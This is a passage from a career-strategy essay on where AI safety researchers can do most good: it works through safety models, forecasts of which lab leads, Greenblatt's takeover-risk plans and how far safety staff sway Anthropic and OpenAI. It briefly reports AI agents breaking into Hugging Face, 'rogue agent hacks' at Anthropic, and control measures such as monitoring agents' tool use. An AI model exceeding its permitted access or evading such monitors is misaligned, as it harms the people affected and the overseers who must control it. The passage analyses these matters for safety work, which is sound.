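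The result is the opposite for exportable research. If every company will use her findings, the amount of safety work her own employer already does makes no difference, and she should go wherever she produces most. With these numbers, she produces nearly three times as much on the large team. So the case for concentration is good for someone whose research will spread and weak for someone who will install safeguards at her own company. This fits the distinction Shlegeris drew when he exempted Anthropic.

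### O-rings and Swiss cheese

According to another reply to Xu, the answer depends on whether safety is more like an O-ring or Swiss cheese. The O-ring comparison is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The failure of that seal could kill the crew even if everything else on the shuttle worked perfectly. When every part has to work, the chance of success is found by multiplying together the chances that each part works.

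Suppose a company needs to get five things right to be safe. At a careful company, four of them each have a 90% chance of working and the fifth has a 50% chance. A new hire who raises the fifth to 90% lifts the company's overall chance from 33% to 59%. At a careless company, where all five have a 50% chance, the same improvement lifts the overall chance from about 3% to less than 6%. She therefore does about ten times as much good at the careful company. One of Xu's critics used similar reasoning and hoped to make Anthropic "the one actually good scaling lab", because its safety culture seemed close enough to good that more people could get it there.

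In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, and a disaster happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Suppose each safeguard independently stops 70% of dangerous actions. A company's first safeguard then raises the share it stops from zero to 70%, while its fourth raises it from 97.3% to about 99.2%. Under this model, the first few safety researchers at a company do most of the good, which favours spreading researchers across companies and supports the claim that having ten is much better than having none.

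Protecting a model's weights is closer to the O-ring case, because a thief needs only one way in, while monitoring is more like Swiss cheese, since a second check can catch what the first one missed. A security engineer may therefore do little good at a company that neglects the rest of its security, but someone who builds monitoring could be very useful at a company that has none.

The O-ring picture can also describe the whole industry. If any one company's AI could cause a global catastrophe, people are safe only if every company is careful. That favours sending people to the least careful company, provided they can improve it. If they can't, even excellent safety work elsewhere won't prevent a catastrophe, and working on rules that bind every company would make more sense. This may be why the commenter who raised the two pictures added that people who favour the O-ring might be less excited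 about working at any frontier company.

The Swiss cheese model also gives a reason not to put everyone in one place. Its arithmetic assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but people who work together and share the same ideas may leave the same holes. Carlsmith lists three concerns about Anthropic drawing in so much of the field's talent: groupthink, the field's overexposure to a single point of failure, and the possibility that people may become less willing to criticise Anthropic.

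Carlsmith accepts that these concerns are real and joined Anthropic anyway. He writes that, for the most part, he is "just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration of safety-focused people there. He sees some benefit in having more colleagues with a similar focus, but his main reason is that the particular job he wanted was notably better for him at Anthropic. Someone offered work that several companies need could not give that reason. Carlsmith thinks the concentration should make safety-focused people consider carefully how much they would add at Anthropic compared with a nonprofit, a government or another AI company.

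## Whether to work where transformative AI is likely to come first

A safety researcher can do excellent work, and her colleagues can use all of it, without preventing any harm if another company's AI determines the outcome. People who worry about this want to work wherever transformative AI is likely to come first.

### The argument, step by step

The first-developer argument has four premises:

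1. The first company to build transformative AI will settle how things turn out, because its systems will speed up its own research and leave competitors behind.
2. The safety of the other companies' systems will therefore make little difference.
3. Safety staff mainly improve the systems of the company they work for.
4. People can tell in advance which companies are likely to be first.

If all four are true, the value of a safety job is proportional to the employer's chance of being first. A job at a company with a 30% chance is then worth six times as much as the same job at a company with a 5% chance.

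Whether one company can settle the outcome depends on how far ahead it is. A company with a year's lead could use its AI to build still better AI, and its competitors might never catch up. It would also have time to be careful. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to stay ahead, partly because it could "cash in" some of a healthy lead to work on alignment, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. His reasoning about countries also applies to companies. A company with a year's lead can stop for six months to investigate a worrying test result and still be first, but if its lead is only three weeks, the same pause lets a competitor get there first. A safety hire at the leading company can therefore achieve most when the lead is long and the company's leaders are willing to give up some of it.

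The claim that other companies' systems won't matter is harder to defend, because a model can help someone make a pathogen without being the best in the world. The claim that staff mainly improve their own employer's systems is true of people who install safeguards, but not of people whose research other companies can use.

### A careless leader or several careless equals

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris gave different advice for an "irresponsible leader", where a careless company is clearly ahead, and "some irresponsible equals", where several companies are level and at least some are careless. The argument for working where transformative AI is likely to come first is much stronger in the first situation.

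If an irresponsible company leads AI development, its systems would probably be decisive, so a safety measure does little good unless that company adopts it. Shlegeris therefore suggests that the careful companies behind it do research the leader can adopt. A researcher at one of those companies would then choose different projects. For example, she might develop a cheap way to monitor any company's coding agents and put off improvements that only work with her employer's own training methods.

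For this to happen, the careful company must know and accept that it is behind. One commenter found it very hard to imagine a company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. Companies keep important information about their models private, so none can easily be sure that another is far ahead. The commenter suggested that companies look for ways to prove a lead without revealing anything that would help others catch up.

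Among equally irresponsible companies, which one develops transformative AI first hardly matters, because a company that does so three weeks later has systems that are just as dangerous. If three companies develop it within weeks of each other, two might be careful, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the third is careless and has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 23%. Eliminating all the risk at one of the careful companies would lower that by 1.6 percentage points. Cutting the careless company's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would lower it by 1.9 percentage points.

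This supports Shlegeris's advice that staff at the careless company concentrate on preventing its own catastrophes. A researcher who expects this future should pay less attention to which company is ahead and more to which companies will have dangerous systems at all, how careless they are, and whether she could make them more careful.

### Plans A to D

How much her choice of employer matters could also depend on political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much will there is to prevent an AI takeover and by the resulting lead time, which is the time available for safety work before a competitor catches up. Greenblatt is Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research.

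| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody, though a small team inside the company does what it can | None that the company will spend |

Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one person's judgements, but if they are even roughly right, moving the world from Plan D to Plan A would do far more good than any one employee could do within Plan D.

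Even so, he thinks people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, and both depend heavily on company staff. Which company a person joins matters most under these two plans, though for different reasons in each.

Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of a few months to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over much of the remaining work, including making their own successors safe. Greenblatt expects this handover to be quick and possibly "janky". Only the leading company has this extra time, so a researcher at another company can help only from outside. She would also need to join before the pause begins, because someone hired at the start of a two-month pause would spend much of it learning how the company's systems work. Plan C is therefore the strongest case for trying to guess which company will lead, but it also requires that company to be willing to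 pause.

Under Plan D, the company won't slow down, and a small team with limited computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. Several companies could be in this position at once. The researcher needs to be at a company that builds dangerous systems, but that company doesn't have to be the first to do so.

Her choice of company matters less under Plans A and B, because governments would set the pace for whichever company she joined. Under Plan E, the priority is to create political will, and she may be able to do that better from outside the companies.

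### Who is ahead in late 2026

Public test results show no company with a lead long enough for Plan C. In the first half of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its Capabilities Index, or about four months. At that rate, a lead of two to nine months would be roughly 4 to 18 points. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied at about 174 on November 26. The Artificial Analysis index also ranks both companies ahead of Google.

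Commentators disagree about what this means. Parekh thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are about even in a "two-horse race". Eight days later, Pejic (2026) used the same phrase in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, but described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous sale.

Public models also give an incomplete picture, because companies test and use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a measure of how well the company's models predict the next piece of text (lower is better). Parekh read values of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model off the company's chart. Going from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra had lowered the figure by only about 0.02. So OpenAI has a model noticeably better than its public ones. But each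 company calculates this measure on its own data, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, which has unreleased models too.

Computing power is a slower-moving indicator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each company was using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have estimated each company's chance of developing the first AGI.

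| Company | Computing power in December 2025, in millions of H100s (90% range) | Chance of the first AGI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 21.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 33.1% (for Alphabet) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 26.4% |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Part of the remaining 19% |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | Part of the remaining 19% |

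The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases its figures largely on developers' electricity capacity and spending. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are the hardest to estimate because their parent companies also use chips for other things. The totals also include chips used to answer customers' questions, which made up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. A company with fewer chips and fewer customers might therefore have as much computing power left for research as a company with more of both.

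The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has probably narrowed since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has also committed to more future spending than OpenAI, about $895 billion compared with $750 billion by Parekh's count.

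The first-developer argument depends on how likely each company is to develop transformative AI first, and the closest thing to a direct estimate of this is a Metaculus forecast. In *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. This is weak evidence, because only 78 people contributed, they were forecasting AGI, which may not be the same as transformative AI, and the figures predate the models released that autumn. Even so, the figures have been fairly stable. By June 2026, Anthropic had risen by about eight points and the other two were almost unchanged. Google DeepMind was also the favourite in two play-money markets on Manifold when The Information looked at them.

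If the researcher accepts the June figures, a job at Google DeepMind is worth about 1.5 times as much as an equally good job at OpenAI. Team size can make a much larger difference, by a factor of 10 or 50. The argument counts more heavily against Meta and xAI, because they share the remaining 19% with every other developer in the world.

### How quickly the lead changes

Forecasting which company will be first also requires forecasting when, and a safety job usually lasts for years. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken first place by June 2026, and Epoch calculated that their median lead was about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

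The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but some of those changes were within one company, as when o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI's progress, counts 12 changes between companies from March 2023 to November 2026, or about one every 3.7 months.

Suppose, as a simple model, that three equally strong companies swap first place at random at that rate, once every 3.7 months on average. Today's leader then has a 39% chance of being in the lead in six months and a 34% chance in a year, compared with 33% for a company picked at random. On this model, a researcher who plans to stay for three years learns almost nothing useful from which company is ahead when she joins.

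Real changes in the lead are probably less frequent, because Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead. ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, but Epoch's history of leading models puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and its uncertainty range for each of these two models is more than ten points wide. Many of the 12 changes may have been similar near-ties.

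Leads might also start to last longer, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could extend a small lead instead of losing it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. According to Globaia's summary, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. METR has made this assessment only for Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether other companies have sped up as much.

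How much this matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027, without specifying which company would build it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expressed scepticism and noted that, as far as its author knew, no other AI company had an official forecast. On November 10, 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. Globaia describes this as an AI that can do all of a company's coding and has research judgement as good as that of the company's best people. If the forecasters are right, the researcher should care more about which company will be strongest in the next year and less about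 which will be strongest in three years. That makes today's ranking somewhat more important, and companies' current computing power even more so.

Predictions about particular companies have a poor record even over short periods. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Meta to overtake Google in frontier AI within six months, according to 卜's *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. In the November rankings by Artificial Analysis, Meta's best model was still 16 points behind Google's. xAI's position has been just as hard to predict. In mid-2026 its best model on Epoch's list was 12 points behind the leader, or about six months at the rate above. In August it matched OpenAI on Artificial Analysis' index, and by October, under the new tests, it was out of the top six. A researcher who had turned xAI down in June because it was too far behind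 might have thought the decision wrong in August but right again by October.

### If the leader's advantage doesn't last

Even a company that builds transformative AI first may not be the only one to have it for long. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, and in October Epoch found them six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The AI Futures forecasters also think China could probably steal the methods used to train a superhuman AI researcher and build its own within a few months. If they are right, good safety work at the leading company would protect the world from that company's systems but not from those China builds with the stolen methods.

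The choice of company still matters even if competitors soon copy the leader, because the leader could use its few months ahead to develop defences or persuade governments to act. Safety methods can also spread, though less reliably than capabilities, since a competitor makes money by copying a better training method but has much less reason to copy a precaution that slows its product down. A researcher at the leading company who expects fast copying should therefore work on precautions that slow products down so little that competitors would want to adopt them.

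Governments might also take the decisions away from the companies. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet the most capable models before their wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis for a standards body that would test models across the industry. Siegler noted there was still no formal agreement to pause or slow down. Vetting releases falls far short of the one to three years of Plan B, let alone Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common criticisms of a 2026 scenario also called Plan A, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

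If a government did take control, it would matter less which company came first, but experience at a leading company might become more valuable. Officials would need people who understood the most capable systems, and most of those people would be working at the leading companies. This is a reason to work at any of the top three, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Finally, a company that never leads can still cause a catastrophe. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, every company that reaches that level needs good safeguards, including one that gets there six months after the leader. The leader's head start might reduce the danger, for example if its AI had already helped design vaccines or repair vulnerable software. But developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than six months, however good the AI is.

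A researcher's speciality affects how much weight she should give to whether a company is likely to build transformative AI first. If she studies misalignment in the most capable systems, she has good reason to work where those systems are built, particularly if she thinks the first of them could escape human control. Someone who builds safeguards against misuse has less reason to join the leading company, because her work is needed at any company whose models are capable enough to be misused.

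## How far safety staff change decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI make the two strongest public models, so a researcher who wants to work where transformative AI may be built first is likely to consider both. But if her employer ignores her findings, its chance of being first adds nothing to the direct value of her job. Outsiders can't measure how much either company acts on its safety staff's findings, so they have to rely on the few public cases in which safety staff wanted the company to make a sacrifice and it either did or refused.

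Safety staff can influence a company by writing rules before a decision comes up, advising on releases, controlling computing power, showing leaders evidence, or threatening to leave. The public record is fuller for OpenAI because several of its safety leaders have left and talked about their time there, while much of what outsiders know about Anthropic comes from the company itself.

### Who makes the final decision

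OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must have safeguards during development.

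OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members and chair. He can decide without the group's participation, so it cannot block a decision by delaying. Only the board can reverse his decision. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information, so a safety researcher has some chance of finding out when a release went against the group's advice.

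Anthropic also leaves the final decision to executives. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive decided together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Anthropic gave to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as similar to the earlier ones. An officer who shares the decision has more formal power than a group that only gives advice. But as a founder, Kaplan has a stake in the company's commercial success, and ordinary safety staff can't block a release at either company.

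### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Safety staff should have more influence if the company has publicly committed in advance to what it will do when a model crosses a set threshold. They then only need to show that a model has crossed it, and leaders who want to go ahead anyway have to break the promise. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, for example, required the company to pause if it couldn't provide the protections that a model's capabilities called for.

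Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections worked roughly as planned. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that its teams built better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, because they had to meet this standard. The company switched the protections on when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to require them. This is the best-documented case of safety findings altering an Anthropic release. But the company describes the burden as reasonable, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if a safeguard set it back several months.

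In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

Anthropic's announcement gives more detailed reasons. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments to act, but safety had won little support in the US federal government. Some of the protections for more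 capable models also looked impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND, for example, considers its highest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument, though, is that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. The argument has force for people who think Anthropic's place at the frontier reduces risk, but it could justify going ahead in almost any circumstances, because there will nearly always be a less careful competitor.

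OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor.

Anthropic now keeps one list of protections it plans to provide whatever other developers do, and another of stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to follow the stricter list only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, which outsiders review in some circumstances. By July it had revised the policy four more times.

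In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at the company when it made those promises. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Carlsmith left for Anthropic, and has worried about catastrophic risk for years. So a safety-minded employee may have changed Anthropic's most important safety policy, though not in the direction that critics wanted. This is weak evidence of his influence, because the executives had commercial reasons to want the same change.

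### Two pauses in the summer of 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its written threshold for Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the test results had come in over the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI might be the first frontier company to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

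Eleven days later OpenAI confirmed that it had also paused some training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. Forkast treated the Critical rating as already settled by then, but OpenAI still wrote of "preliminary evidence" and made the formal designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*.

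Astra's test results were only part of the reason for OpenAI's slowdown. The company also cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). It had already stopped some models from running code on its research computers in July, immediately after the break-in. On July 28, Altman told a podcast audience that OpenAI might need to pace development, so he may have been willing to slow down before the safety tests came back.

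The tests had a clearer effect on Astra itself. From August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to all work involving the model. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met those rules. Without staff who could test for this level of danger, OpenAI might have slowed down in general but would have had less reason to restrict this model in particular.

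It is less clear that the framework made OpenAI pause. Fortune reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. Its second version requires sufficient safeguards during development, so it requires a pause only if they aren't ready. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it when it announced the pause. Unlike Anthropic, which had changed its rule before it began to matter, OpenAI still had its rule in place.

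The slowdown was short. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause. This may not have been the paused run, since training a new model normally starts with a long stage before reinforcement learning. By September 9, OpenAI had released Astra.

Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the contrast with OpenAI "a bit of a script flip". Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents at the company. A company can pause without thinking it has to. Anthropic did so after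 dropping its commitment, so a written promise was evidently not necessary for a short pause at a company that had just had a public failure.

However, public embarrassment can't explain everything, because Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, before the incidents, according to Nolan. That is a real sacrifice for a company with products to sell, although it isn't publicly known who asked for it.

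OpenAI's pause also changed what safety staff can do day to day. If the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This shifts the burden of proof in favour of safety staff, who normally have to show that something is dangerous before anyone stops it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

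The company already monitored its internal coding agents and riskiest training runs before the summer. Afterwards it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. A safety hire might do a lot of good by building something that her company uses only in a small part of its work until an accident leads it to use it more widely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions".

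### Computing power and OpenAI's reorganisations

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, which leaves less for product and capability teams. In mid-2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its new superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike. The team got about 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew. That is at most a tenth of what OpenAI promised, and less than the 3% Shlegeris imagines for ten worried people at a careless company.

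Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. On leaving, Leike complained that safety had increasingly taken a back seat to products, Fortune reported. This is the worst documented case of safety staff failing to change decisions at either company. The team did not get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it, even though it included one of the company's most senior scientists.

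OpenAI's record on its pledge of computing power for safety research doesn't show that Anthropic does better. Anthropic made no comparable public pledge that outsiders could check, and outsiders can only guess how much computing power its safety researchers get. Someone with an offer from either company should ask how much the team used last month, since actual use is harder to misstate than a promise.

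Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" don't fit much traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* took this remark as an explanation for the departures. He said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI did have people doing alignment research, so the representative may simply not have known the term, but that would be surprising if such research had much influence at the company.

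OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety staff. Gizmodo lists a series of departures and dissolved teams, including Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. That team seems to have succeeded the superalignment team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke left in July after two years as head of safety systems, a role that covered alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

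Like the break-up of the preparedness team, the merger could bring safety staff closer to the people making decisions. But if the same person is responsible for research progress and for safety, she may settle conflicts between the two without the chief executive ever hearing about them. The pause came only a month after the merger, so putting safety under research evidently didn't stop safety test results from reaching the company's leaders, though that month was unusual.

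### Whether it matters whom a safety team hires

Some critics think none of this should matter much to an applicant. One argued that safety teams at most of these companies exist mainly to reassure the public and to make models more useful by making them disobey less often. If so, it hardly matters whom the teams hire, because the company will use only the work that serves those ends. The critic cited an OpenAI researcher's remark that the company is heavily biased towards safety work that also makes models more capable.

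A researcher who disagreed called the claim very false for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and fairly false for OpenAI. The researcher thought a lot depends on the team, since some follow the company's incentives while others look for risk-reducing measures that even an unconcerned company won't resist. The researcher added that incentives sometimes favor safety, because no company wants its model to assist a bioterrorist. In reply, the critic who had made the claim allowed that Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be somewhat better, but still thought both used their safety teams mostly for the purposes described.

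OpenAI's history gives the second view some support. Miles Brundage, who led its policy research and later its AGI readiness team, left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and with driving the first several system cards. These are reports on a model's risks that OpenAI publishes at launch, and it was still publishing them two years after he left. This is his own assessment, and the company might eventually have adopted both practices without his teams.

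David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit because its culture was broken. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they get more dangerous as models become more capable.

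Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "try to make good choices". But he complained that people who are always rushing to the next launch rarely get to consider a major change. He had never knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He also described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alarm, until somebody stopped it by hand. He wanted companies to borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries and, before building much stronger systems, to develop a science that can show whether a model will behave safely when nobody is watching.

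OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so two months earlier, partly under the framework Robinson helped write, so his career is decent evidence that one employee can affect what OpenAI does. But he knew about the pause when he wrote the essay and still concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

He may have underestimated one way to influence decisions from inside. In September, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. 华尔街见闻 reports that Christiano wrote when he joined that there was a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. The committee can review the chief executive's decisions, so worried staff now have a sympathetic expert in a position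 to question those decisions, provided their warnings reach the committee.

### The threat to leave

A mass threat to resign at OpenAI worked against the people who had raised safety concerns. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the only reason it gave was that he had not been consistently candid with it. Later reporting revealed that the board's concerns included inaccurate information he had given it about the company's formal safety processes. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), 745 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and he was back within five days. Most of those who signed did not work on safety.

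By 2026, researchers were using their influence to push for more caution. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios on October 2, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Anthropic researchers had complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

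Curi attributes this power to scarcity. The best machine learning researchers are so hard to find that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. These researchers can make models more capable. A safety researcher may share their views but lack their leverage, and OpenAI was willing to fire three safety researchers that autumn.

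To keep an employee, a company should give up at most what it would lose if she left, multiplied by how much refusing her request raises the chance that she leaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a top capability researcher would delay the next model by ten days, and that refusing her request makes her 20 percentage points more likely to leave. The company should then accept a delay of up to two days to satisfy her. If losing a safety researcher would delay the model by only one day, and a refusal raised her chance of leaving by the same amount, the company should accept a delay of less than five hours.

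But the safety researcher can also persuade her colleagues. If her evidence convinces 20 top capability researchers, and each becomes five percentage points more likely to leave over the issue, the company should accept a delay of up to ten days, 50 times what she could get by threatening to quit. Some of this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where several colleagues who stayed endorsed Jacob Coxon's concerns after he resigned. Safety staff therefore have reason to stay on good terms with capability researchers and to present results in a form they find convincing. This also favours joining a company where many capability researchers already worry about catastrophic risk.

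The influence of staff is hard to judge from the biggest employee campaign of 2026 because company leaders joined it. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei, two other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the two training pauses as a direct result of the letter. But leaders who sign a letter on the day it comes out probably agreed with much of it already. The letter may still have helped by showing each company that its competitors' staff wanted the same thing.

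OpenAI's new support for regulation is also hard to credit to its employees alone. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good, but that the company's positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. People close to the companies told her that executives had noticed the political backlash against AI, concluded that some regulation was coming, and decided to shape it instead of just resisting. One source close to the Trump administration nevertheless thought the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

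Brockman's cancelled donation is better evidence of employee power than the bills are, because researchers objected to a specific plan and he then dropped it. But the backlash against AI could have changed his mind, and the researchers who objected were not necessarily safety staff.

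## Safety jobs where leaders dismiss or neglect catastrophic risk

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both companies have given something up to make one less likely. Meta and xAI have weaker records, so a researcher with an offer from either has to ask whether a safety job can do much good when the company's leaders may not care about the danger.

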